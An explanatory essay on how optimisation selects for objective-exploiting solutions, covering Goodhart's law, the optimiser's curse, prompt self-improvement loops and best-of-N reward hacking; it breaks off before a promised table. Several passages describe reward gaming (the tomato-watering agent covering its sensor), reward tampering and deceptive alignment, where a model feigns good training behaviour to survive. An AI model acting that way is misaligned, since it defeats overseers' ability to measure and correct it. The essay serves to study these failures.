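# How optimisation selects for solutions that exploit the objective

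## What selection means when a learning process searches

Machine learning produces programs by search. An engineer who wants a system that translates sentences or steers a car chooses a measure of success instead of writing out the system's rules. The engineer then runs a procedure that tries many possible systems, or many small variations on one, and keeps those that score well. A *candidate* is any solution the search could keep: an answer, a program, a setting of the numerical weights in a neural network, or a whole trained model. The *intended goal* is what the designers want the solution to achieve, and the *proxy score* is the number the search uses to compare candidates. The score stands in for the goal because the goal is usually too hard to write down. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of driving "safely and comfortably", which nobody knows how to express fully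 as a formula.

An *exploit* is a way to raise the proxy score without serving the intended goal. In academic hiring, for example, universities want researchers who discover true things, but a committee cannot wait to see which findings hold up, so it counts publications. Weak study designs yield plenty of publishable false positives. Laboratories that use such designs do well, others copy their methods, and research gets worse. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) modelled this process in *The natural selection of bad science* and stressed that it requires no deliberate cheating, only that publication weighs heavily in careers.

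*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a machine learning agent rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

### What counts as keeping

Most neural networks get their weights by gradient descent. The procedure measures the network's error on some examples (the *loss*), calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that loss, and makes all the changes at once. It repeats this step, perhaps millions of times. Each step is $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla L(\theta_t)$, where $\theta$ is the list of weights, $L$ the loss and $\eta$ a small step size. The candidates are settings of the weights, and "keeping" one means overwriting the old setting with a nearby one that should do better. This is a weak sense of "keeping", since the procedure never compares two finished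 networks and discards one. The essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes searches, which can try many options, from controllers such as a heat-seeking missile, which get a single path. It still classes gradient descent as a search, partly because only the end result matters. People disagree about whether gradient descent compares candidates in any stronger sense.

In reinforcement learning, the model tries something (a move in a game, a patch to some software), a reward function scores the outcome, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more probable. The candidates for selection are the attempts, and the tendency to repeat a well-rewarded attempt survives, along with whatever inside the model produced it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes a model's aims, gives an example where grabbing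 nearby trash is rewarded, so training strengthens the circuits that make trash-grabbing more likely when trash is near. Training can't reinforce an attempt the model never makes, so a high-reward exploit can go unused for a whole training run.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs or weight settings. It scores every member, copies high scorers more often than low ones, makes random changes to the copies, and repeats the process. The individuals are the candidates and copying determines which are kept, so the word "selection" applies literally. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, ran a simpler version with copying but no random changes. Each simulated model held a set of beliefs, and each belief had a test signal, which affected copying, and a true value to the world, which did not. When signal and value were uncorrelated,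 the share of beliefs with a good signal but negative value rose from a quarter to about 35% after selection. When they were perfectly correlated, there were no such beliefs before or after selection. Eicher invented the distributions, so the numbers illustrate a mechanism but don't measure real systems.

### The arithmetic of a filter

One relation covers the simplest version of all this. Suppose candidates come in kinds, and kind $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of what the process produces before scores enter into it. That share is the *prior*. If a candidate of kind $k$ survives selection with probability $s_k$, then the share of kind $k$ among the survivors is

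$$q_k=\frac{p_k\,s_k}{\sum_j p_j\,s_j}.$$

The denominator is the overall survival rate, so the share after selection is proportional to the prior share times the chance of being kept. Biologists write natural selection in the same form, with reproductive fitness in place of $s_k$, and *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) compares their equation with Bayes' rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. The two match term by term, but only for the reweighting of kinds that already exist. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) describes Bayesian updating as corresponding to natural selection "without variation". Evolutionary search also makes new candidates from the ones it kept, which the formula leaves out.

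Now take a filter with a flaw. Exploiters are 1% of candidates and pass it with probability 0.9, while all the others pass with probability 0.1. Start with 100,000 candidates and apply three such filters in a row, each independent of the others:

| Filters passed | Exploiters left | Others left | Exploiters' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 900 | 9,900 | about 8% |
| 2 | 810 | 990 | 45% |
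| 3 | 729 | 99 | about 88% |

The share of exploiters rises from 1% to 88%, although their number falls. No candidate changes along the way. The whole rise is a *selection effect*, a difference between the kept candidates and the original candidates caused by how the process chose which ones to keep.

Each filter multiplies the odds of exploiter to non-exploiter by nine, because exploiters pass with probability 0.9 and non-exploiters with probability 0.1. Only the ratio of the pass rates affects the shares, so rates of 0.09 and 0.01 would give the same percentages with far fewer survivors. The prior matters just as much. If exploiters start at one in a million, they are still below 0.1% of survivors after three filters and become a majority only after seven. The calculation also assumes that the filters are independent. If the second filter gave every candidate the same result as the first,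 all the survivors would pass again and the share would stay at 8%.

The ratio can also be reversed, so that selection removes bad candidates. Africa and Mani (2026) proved a version of this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* for a process that draws several answers from a language model and keeps the top-scoring one. If misaligned answers become more common as scores rise, this process tends to raise the misaligned share, and drawing more answers strengthens the effect. The effect reverses if misaligned answers become rarer as scores rise. But in experiments on 108 models that they had fine-tuned to misbehave in controlled ways, most of the changes they saw occurred without the link between score and misalignment that this explanation requires. They attributed much of the change to retraining the models on text the models had generated. A bad result after selection is therefore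 not, by itself, evidence that selection caused it.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind this. Its basic model is a filter like the one above, in which a "regulator" has a goal $G$, can see only a metric $M$, and admits whatever has $M\geq c$ for some threshold $c$.

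The *regressional* variant needs nothing but noise. If $M$ equals $G$ plus a random error, then choosing for high $M$ means choosing partly for high error. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Height does go with ability, but the chosen players will predictably disappoint anyone who expects the general trend to hold as strongly for them. (This is the optimiser's curse, the tendency of the best-looking option to fall short of its estimate.)

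In the *extremal* variant, selection moves into a region where the relation between metric and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read correctly in ordinary weather but too low in winds beyond its design limits, so a rule linking measured wind speed to damage would fail in the worst storms.

Simple filtering can produce both of those effects. The *causal* variant requires somebody to intervene, for example by carrying an umbrella to make it rain, which fails because umbrellas are correlated with rain but don't cause it. The *adversarial* variant requires another agent with goals of its own. In the (possibly apocryphal) story behind the phrase "cobra effect", British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

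*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant is not really Goodhart's law. This seems right about the name, though the mechanism is real. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relation between goal and proxy. With steady noise that relation does not collapse, because height predicts skill among the chosen players by the same rule as before. Manheim and Garrabrant also acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

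A harder problem is that the categories overlap. Demski and Garrabrant find that an agent seizing control of its own reward signal could count as extremal (ordinary actions leave the signal alone, but the very highest-scoring ones tamper with it), as causal (tampering breaks the link between signal and goal), or perhaps as a fifth type. They also suggest, as a rough rule rather than a measured result, that the four types tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimisation increases.

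### Three things "adversarial" can mean

The cobra breeders knew about the reward and acted to collect it. In discussions of machine learning, the word "adversarial" is used more broadly and can apply to any candidate whose high score is misleading. It covers at least three different situations.

A candidate may score well by luck. In the worked example, 9,900 of the 10,800 candidates that pass the first filter are non-exploiters that passed by chance. The second filter removes nine in ten of these because its measurement is independent of the first.

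Another candidate may exploit the score without aiming to. Bad laboratory methods do this, and the agent with the bucket may well do so too. Because the flaw is in the score, the candidate will pass again if it is measured the same way, but repairing the score does help. If the reward had counted every dry tomato, seen or unseen, the agent would have gained nothing from the bucket.

Another kind of candidate models the selection process and acts to survive it. Demski and Garrabrant describe a learned system that does well on the training objective only to stay in existence, while it looks for signs that training has ended and it can stop pretending. Repairing the score may only lead such a system to do well on the repaired score, and the damage comes after selection has ended.

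The filter formula cannot distinguish these cases because it contains only a survival probability. Often an observer cannot distinguish them either. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* criticises people who see models cheat on tasks but do not ask why, even though the answer helps predict what the model will do later. A model that coherently seeks reward has reason to find new ways of getting it as its abilities grow, whereas a model with a patchwork of habits tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue an unprecedented strategy competently.

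Demski and Garrabrant also argue that a large and rich enough search space is "bound to" contain elements that implement adversarial strategies. That is plausible, but the argument also needs a prior that describes how likely the search is to produce those elements. A strategy that the search would produce once in $10^{30}$ attempts will almost certainly never receive a score.

### Where inner misalignment comes in

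*Inner misalignment* means that a trained model pursues an aim that differs from the objective it was trained on. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish this from the outer problem of making the training objective match what the designers intended. They focus on mesa-optimisers, which are learned models that themselves search for ways to reach an objective. In their toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. The agent may learn to seek doors, or it may learn to seek red things. If it learns to seek red things, then in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, it will navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

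Most selection effects don't require the learned system to have an aim of its own. A solution can be selected because it got a lucky score, for example. When an agent told to water tomatoes puts a bucket over its head so that it sees no dry ones, the failure is an outer one, meaning that the fault is in the reward. The agent was rewarded for not seeing dry tomatoes, so an agent trying only to maximise its reward would also have used the bucket.

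In the maze, by contrast, selection fails to remove the wrong aim but does not favour it. A door-seeker and a red-seeker of equal skill behave identically in training, so they survive with equal probability. The filter formula therefore leaves their relative shares where the prior put them. In *The Inner Alignment Problem* (2019), a separately posted part of the same work, Hubinger and colleagues attribute the difficulty to scoring models by their output. They imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, with reward for the light. A model that values button presses and one that values light will both press as often as they can. The training data contain a clue, since the reward arrives with the light rather than the press, but the clue does not affect which model scores better.

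Selection can also favour a wrong aim if it scores higher than the right one. When the reward is flawed, a model that pursues reward will outscore one that pursues what the designers meant, so the ratio rises above one, as it did for the exploiters. A model that behaves well in training only to protect some other aim (deceptive alignment) could score equally well. In such cases the flawed reward, an outer failure, helps determine which aims survive.

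The line between inner and outer misalignment is not always sharp. *Outer vs inner misalignment* points out that when a model meets situations very unlike its training, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the original reward to them. The maze is a simple example because "reached a door" has a clear meaning for blue doors. If the reward had instead been a person's approval, given only in mazes with red doors, there might be no settled fact about what that person would have approved of elsewhere. It might then be unclear whether the model had the wrong aim or the designers had left the objective unfinished.

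## Why the best-scoring candidate is usually overrated

Random measurement error is enough to cause the optimiser's curse. An engineer who tests several programs on a sample of tasks gets only a rough estimate of how good each one is, and the program that scores highest has usually had some luck. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average.

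The proof is short. Let candidate $i$ have true value $\mu_i$ and estimate $V_i$, with $E[V_i]=\mu_i$. Let $w$ be the candidate with the highest estimate and $b$ the one that is really best. The winner's estimate is never below the estimate for $b$, so on average it is at least $\mu_b$. No candidate is truly better than $b$, so the winner's true value is on average at most $\mu_b$. Together these give

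$$E[V_w]\;\geq\;\mu_b\;\geq\;E[\mu_w].$$

The two ends are equal only if the best candidate always comes top. The score is unbiased for any candidate the engineer names before the test, but not for $w$, because the errors helped decide which candidate $w$ is.

The gap is easiest to calculate when all $N$ candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The winner's score then overstates its quality by $\sigma\kappa_N$ on average, where $\kappa_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of $\kappa_N$ is 0.85 for three candidates, 1.77 for sixteen and 2.51 for a hundred.

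Suppose sixteen programs each have a true accuracy of 50%, and each takes a test of 16 independent items. The standard deviation of a measured accuracy is $\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5/16}=0.125$, or 12.5 points. The highest of sixteen normally distributed scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 72%, which overstates its true accuracy by about 22 points. With 256 items, the standard deviation falls to about 3.1 points and the overstatement to about 5.5. Sixteen times as many items reduce the overstatement only to a quarter, because the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of items. The overstatement also grows slowly with the number of candidates. On the 16-item test, a hundred programs instead of sixteen would raise it from 22 points to about 30.

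Real differences between candidates weaken the effect, since the best one then depends less on luck to score highest. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with equally spaced true values and noise of standard deviation 1. The expected disappointment was 0.85 when the options were equal, 0.54 when neighbours were 1 apart and 0.07 when they were 3 apart. These figures come from their 2007 correction. The original paper gave 0.22 for the middle case, which made the effect seem to shrink faster than it does. At a spacing of 1, choosing the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time, but the chosen option's estimate is still too high by about half a standard deviation on average.

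The best-scoring candidate can still be a good choice. The mistake, as Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse*, is to treat its score as a fair estimate of its value. In the example with sixteen equal programs, picking the luckiest does no harm, but believing that it is 72% accurate might do a lot.

The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what one would have expected before the test. If true values vary across candidates around a mean $m$ with standard deviation $s$, and both they and the errors are normal, the best estimate of a candidate's value is

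$$m+h^2(V_i-m),\qquad h^2=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

If true accuracies spread around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, $h^2$ is about 0.14 on a 16-item test and 0.72 on a 256-item test. A program that beats the average by 20 points on the short test is therefore probably only about 3 points better than average. The program with the highest corrected estimate will, on average, be as accurate as estimated, because the correction already accounts for the data used to choose it. But this holds only if $m$ and $s$, which describe the prior, are right, and an engineer rarely knows the prior in advance.

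### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, applied this reasoning to language models that rewrite their own instructions. (The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the contractor who wins with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.) The loop starts with a current instruction, the incumbent. In each generation, a model writes $K$ new versions, and the loop scores them on a selection set of $n$ items. Under *greedy* acceptance, the highest-scoring new version replaces the incumbent if it scores better.

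The measured gain of version $k$ over the incumbent is

$$\hat\Delta_k=\Delta_k+c+\eta_k.$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the true effect of rewrite $k$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ across rewrites. The term $c$ is an error that all the rewrites share. For example, if the incumbent happened to do badly on these items, every rewrite looks like an improvement. The term $\eta_k$ is an error specific to rewrite $k$, with standard deviation $e_\eta$. The shared error shifts every rewrite's score equally, so it can't change which one comes top, but it can change whether that one scores above the incumbent.

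Hu and Tang's reliability ratio is $h_w^2=s^2/(s^2+e_\eta^2)$, the fraction of the spread among measured rewrites that reflects real differences. If the top rewrite measures 10 points above its generation's average and the ratio is 0.3, its real lead is 3 points on average. Animal breeders use the same relation, $R=h^2S$, to predict how far the offspring of selected parents will exceed the herd, and call it the breeder's equation. With a fresh selection set, the top rewrite's gain over the incumbent is too high by

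$$(1-h_w^2)\,\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e_\eta^2}$$

on average. When the rewrites do not differ at all, this reduces to the $\sigma\kappa_N$ of the sixteen equal programs, with the individual error as the noise.

A loop that repeatedly keeps the best-scoring candidate can appear to make steady progress even when nothing improves. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, worked out what happens when every proposal is exactly as good as the starting system and all the scoring errors are independent. Counting the starting system as the first, the $i$-th system scored is the best so far with probability $1/i$, so the expected number of accepted changes is $\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$, or 2.9 for 25 proposals and 4.2 for 99. Although the true gain is zero, the reported gain after 99 proposals averages about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise.

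If the proposed rewrites are harmful, true performance falls while the log contains only gains, because the loop accepts only changes that appear to be improvements. Suppose every rewrite lowers accuracy by 2 points, the individual errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, there is no shared error, and the loop draws new test items in each generation. With four rewrites per generation, the chance that at least one appears to be an improvement is $1-\Phi(0.4)^4$, or about 82%, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Over 20 generations, the loop accepts about 16 changes and loses about 33 points of accuracy. Sixteen times as many items would cut the acceptance rate to about 20% and the loss to about 8 points. Generating more rewrites per generation would increase the loss, because at least one would be more likely to appear to be an improvement by chance. This is the regressional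 variant of Goodhart's law, compounded over generations.

### What the loops reported and what they gained

To see how often rewrites really help, Hu and Tang also scored every candidate in their loops on 600 held-out items, which the loops never used to choose between candidates. They mostly used small models from the Qwen2.5 family. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 intents (Banking77) and solving school arithmetic problems (GSM8K). Each loop began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question."

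On TREC, 75 to 100% of the first rewrites helped. After the first generation, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace, depending on the model and task, and rewrites lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points on average. Larger models' rewrites were not much better. In a check that selected winners on 16 items, the winner's real lead over its generation was only 1 to 51% of its measured lead.

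They then fixed their hypotheses in writing and tested them on four combinations of model and task, with new held-out items and eight runs per condition. The clearest result was that the loops' own scores were less inflated when there were more selection items. With 16 selection items, the final instruction's selection score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256 items. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77.

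The results gave less support to the other hypotheses. Hu and Tang expected larger selection sets to produce better instructions. They did on TREC, where the smaller model gained 24.2 held-out points with 256 items and 13.7 with 16, and the larger model gained 20.4 and 14.0. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points and could easily be chance. Hu and Tang also expected greedy loops with 16 items to make the model worse on Banking77, as three earlier runs had suggested. The new loops ended 0.6 points below the starting instruction, with four of eight runs ending lower, while their selection scores rose by 12.5 points.

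Experimental support for the claim that performance can fall as scores rise is therefore mixed. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) did find such a fall in one setting, where no real improvement was available. Greedy loops that reused 40 test items made 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72 and 100% of those changes showed no benefit on separate test items, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. Both studies support the weaker claim that selection scores can rise a long way without any real improvement.

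The best-scoring candidate is more likely to be overrated when optimisation starts from a good instruction, because there is less left to improve. When loops with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from a competent instruction and used 16 selection items, the average reported gain on TREC was 14.8 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points, which is within the noise. With 256 items, the reported gain was 6.0 points and the held-out gain was 4.6.

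The problem also occurs outside the loops built for the study. Hu and Tang tested two published tools for optimising prompts. GEPA rewrites an instruction based on failures and returns the version that scores best on a validation set reused throughout. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed collection of instructions and searches among them. The figures below are averages over five runs, in percentage points.

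| Tool and task | Validation items | Reported gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
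| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA's real gain on TREC is about the same in both rows, although the reported gain more than halves. Its runs had a fixed budget of evaluations, so a small validation set let it try many more instructions, which may have made up for the poorer measurements. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same instructions with either validation set, and the larger set doubled its real gain on TREC. GEPA's own paper reports accuracy on separate test sets, so these figures do not undermine its results.

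### Why stricter acceptance rules did not win

Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules to reduce the noise that greedy acceptance lets in. One, a Bayesian rule, shrank the measured gains using a prior from earlier runs and accepted a rewrite only if the shrunken gain was still positive. Another, a split-sample rule, picked a winner on half the selection set and required it to beat the incumbent on the other half. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average and the split-sample rule 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant, but Hu and Tang had hypothesised that these rules would do better than greedy acceptance.

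The Bayesian rule did work on single decisions. When Hu and Tang replayed decisions from the earlier runs with fresh items each time, the average greedy decision with 16 items lowered accuracy by 0.47 points. The Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better than the greedy rule in the settings where they could compare the two, mainly because it accepted only 8% of changes, while the greedy rule accepted 44%. Of the changes the Bayesian rule accepted, 59% were harmful, almost the same proportion as for the greedy rule.

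There are two likely reasons why this advantage vanished over whole runs. One is that caution costs the most at the start, when rewrites of a one-sentence instruction really do help. A conventional significance test on 16 items accepted just two changes in eight TREC runs of the smaller model, against 22 for greedy acceptance, and ended 7.4 points behind. Shawn's rule, which lets evidence accumulate until it crosses a threshold, can't accept anything until the new version has at least eight more wins than losses against the old one. Sixteen items rarely provide that. (In Shawn's own experiments, with more items and one large improvement available, the rule found the improvement and accepted nothing else.)

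The other reason is that a reused selection set makes greedy acceptance stricter as the run goes on. An incumbent that won partly by luck keeps its lucky score, and later candidates have to beat that score on the same items. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. Their results are consistent with it. With 16 items, changes accepted against an already selected incumbent overstated their gain by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 predicted by the model for fresh items. In a comparison with three runs on each side, loops that drew new items every generation accepted twice as many changes as loops that reused theirs, but gained 14.4 points rather than 21.3. Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause, but the result suggests that drawing fresh items for each choice is not always better. Reuse makes the final score less trustworthy, but it may also keep the loop from accepting changes that score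 well on new items only by chance.

### How much reuse of a test set matters

Machine learning researchers have reused the same public test sets for years, which could in theory badly inflate their published results. If someone fixes $k$ models in advance and tests them on $n$ items, the worst error grows only like $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. But if each new model may depend on earlier scores, the guarantee becomes exponentially worse in $k$, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

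In practice the inflation has often been small. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and deliberately used test-set accuracy to choose among 30 random training settings per run. This raised reported accuracy by about 0.1 to 0.2 points on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 and by at most 2.8 points on any benchmark. In 35 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Tuning every model this way barely changed the rankings, but tuning only one this way often moved it ahead of a rival that was really better or equal.

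These findings are compatible with the 13 to 20 points from the self-improvement loops. Fregonara and colleagues drew their data from pools of about 2,800 to 60,000 examples, not sets of 16, and random search does not learn from earlier scores. Similar models also tend to succeed and fail on the same items. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers this as a reason why reusing a test set does less harm than theory allows. In the loop model's terms, similar candidates share much of their error, and the shared part does not affect which one wins.

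*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) discusses another explanation, that researchers mostly react to clear new records. A leaderboard that announces only new records reveals little about its hidden test items. This protection weakens when a benchmark reports many criteria, because a model can then be the best in many different ways. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks using only this restricted feedback. Their attack produced a winner that did not hold up on held-out data in 95% of trials on average, compared with 49% when the feedback was a single overall score. They designed the attack to exploit the feedback, so these rates show a vulnerability, not how often this happens in ordinary development.

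Anyone reporting results can reduce this bias with little extra computation by using a separate set of items that played no part in any choice. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 such items removed the average bias from a 16-item loop's reported gain. This took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget, and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points, so measuring a gain of a few points takes several hundred items. Shrinkage based on the loop's own scores needed no extra evaluations and also removed most of the average bias. But it left errors of up to 8.5 points in individual settings, because it can't correct an error that all the candidates share.

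Other controls measure or limit the noise directly. *Phantom Gains* (2026) runs an untrained copy of the model through the same evaluation to measure how much apparent improvement occurs without training. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives an acceptance rule that can reuse one test set for a whole run while keeping the chance of accepting any false improvement below a chosen level. Many studies still lack the basic check of testing the result on tasks that weren't used for selection. Chen and colleagues found this check in 60% of 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, and in 45% of a smaller, hand-coded sample.

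### Luck does not favour an aim

A candidate can get the best score by luck, without exploiting the objective, and luck is no more likely to help one aim than another. If chance errors in the scores have the same spread for every kind of candidate, equally good kinds, such as the door-seekers and red-seekers in the maze, will win in the same proportions as in the prior. Noise can still weaken a test that would otherwise have removed candidates with a wrong aim.

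Testing on new items removes the effect of luck on a score, but it doesn't correct faults in the scoring. Chen and colleagues consider a judge with a systematic bias $b$, such as a liking for long answers, and a second judge that shares a fraction $\lambda$ of it. Even on new tasks, the second judge misstates the true gain by $\lambda$ times the average change in $b$ between the first system and the last. If the same judge is used in the same way for both selection and testing, $\lambda=1$ and the whole bias remains, however many new tasks the test contains. An overstatement that persists on new items but disappears when an unrelated judge does the scoring therefore points to an exploit rather than luck.

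## Why searching more candidates can favour the wrong ones

Chance gives no kind of candidate an advantage as long as scoring errors have the same spread for every kind. But if scores vary more for wrong answers than for right ones, a long enough search will favour wrong answers, even when right answers score higher on average. *Best-of-N* sampling is the simplest example. A language model writes N answers to a question, and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The score usually comes from a *reward model*, a neural network trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Drawing more answers raises the chance that at least one is correct, but it also raises the chance that a wrong one gets an exceptionally high score.

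### The best right answer against the best wrong one

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the model's answers are correct. Among $N$ answers, about $pN$ are correct, and best-of-N succeeds only if the highest score among these exceeds the highest score among the other $(1-p)N$. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out how the outcome changes as $N$ grows.

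A second answer matters only when one of the two is right and the other wrong. It therefore helps if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. When both groups have normally distributed scores, this means the correct answers have the higher mean, $\mu_c>\mu_w$.

At large N the spreads decide the outcome. The highest of $m$ draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is roughly $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$, so the mean's contribution stays fixed while the spread's contribution keeps growing. If wrong answers have the wider spread, $\sigma_w>\sigma_c$, the accuracy of best-of-N tends to zero. If correct answers have the wider spread, it tends to 100%. Combining the two conditions gives four phases:

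| | Correct answers have the wider spread | Wrong answers have the wider spread |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers have the higher mean | Accuracy rises throughout | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| Wrong answers have the higher mean | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy falls throughout |

To estimate where a rise turns into a fall, Yano and colleagues set the two approximate maxima equal and solve for the logarithm of N:

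$$\log N^\star=\tfrac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

Suppose correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a spread of 1, and wrong answers have a mean score of 0. If the wrong answers have a spread of 1.5, the crossover is at $e^2$, or about 7 candidates. If they have a spread of 1.2, it is at $e^{12.5}$, or about 270,000. A small error in measuring the spreads can therefore make the estimated crossover far too high or too low.

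The formula is only a leading-order estimate, since it leaves out $p$ and the smaller terms in the maximum. With a spread of 1.5 and half of all answers correct, numerical integration gives best-of-N an accuracy of 50% at N = 1, 61% at N = 2 and 65% at its peak, near N = 5. Accuracy then falls to 61% at N = 16, 50% just below N = 70 and 22% at N = 1,000. The estimate of 7 is close to the best N here, but best-of-N stays more accurate than a single answer until N is almost 70.

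The fall happens because wrong answers are more likely than correct ones to get very high scores. In this example, a correct answer is 2.2 times as likely as a wrong one to score 1.8. The two are equally likely to score 3.5, and a wrong answer is nearly eight times as likely to score 5. A larger search returns higher-scoring winners, and above 1.8, the higher the winner's score, the less likely it is to be correct.

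The candidates could also be whole trained models. A longer search makes the selected model more likely to have a particular aim only if models with that aim reach extreme scores more often than models without it.

### How often the conditions hold

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 pairings of a maths or programming problem with a model that answered it 10,000 times. Six reward models scored the answers. Correct answers had a higher mean score than incorrect ones in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, their scores also had a narrower spread, which is the condition for accuracy to rise and then fall as more candidates are searched.

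Average accuracy nevertheless kept rising. With the smallest reward model, which has 1.7 billion weights, it went from 32.6% at N = 32 to 37.3% at N = 8,192. On the problems where accuracy did start to decline, it fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. Some fall was certain because that group contains only problems where accuracy declined, but the size of the fall shows that average accuracy can rise despite large losses on some problems.

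Falls may be rarer than the condition predicts because many crossovers lie beyond the largest N tested. Another reason may be that the scores don't fit a normal distribution well. With that same reward model, the wrong answers' scores passed a goodness-of-fit test for normality on only 23% of the problems in one maths set. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, all six reward models gave wrong answers a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. A few very low scores widen the spread without making any wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

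A more direct approach is to measure how good the top-scoring answers are. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, define $Q(u)$ as the average true quality of answers at the $u$-th quantile of the proxy score, where $u=0.99$ marks the start of the top 1%. The average quality of the answer that best-of-N returns is then

$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

The weight $Nu^{N-1}$ is concentrated near $u=1$. At N = 64, half of it lies above about the 99th percentile, so a flaw confined to the top 1% of scores affects about half of all choices. The same flaw would hardly change an average over all answers, and developers usually test reward models with such averages.

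Gui and colleagues applied this to 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of scores went to answers that were worse than average. All six were on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. One reward model did best at N = 2 and lost 5.9 points of accuracy by N = 32. Three others did harm as soon as there was a choice, and cost 7.6 to 17.1 points by N = 32. (These reward models are learned judges of a program's text, so this is a different problem from loopholes in test code.)

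The two figures, six in 65 and 71%, measure different things. Yano and colleagues counted individual problems whose scores met a condition for eventual failure. Gui and colleagues averaged over many questions and looked for harm with at most 32 answers, which is too few to show much about the top 1%.

True quality can switch between rising and falling more than once as N grows, so one rise or fall doesn't settle what happens at larger N. Suppose an answer is good if its score lies between the 90th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 9% of the time at N = 1, 70% at N = 20, 6% at N = 500 and 99% at N = 50,000. This is a counterexample to a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025), which states that true quality turns at most once as N grows, for any bounded measure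 of quality. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker result that does hold, that $V(N)$ has no more turns than $Q(u)$.

### Rare but enormous errors

Best-of-N can also fail when every answer is subject to the same kind of error, if very large errors are common enough. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, and quality is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An answer with score $s$ has either quality 1 and an error of $s-1$ or quality 0 and an error of $s$. The odds that it is good depend on how much likelier the smaller error is. The table gives these odds for three kinds of error: normal with standard deviation 1, Laplace (whose density falls by a factor of $e$ per unit), and a power law whose density falls as $1/x^3$.

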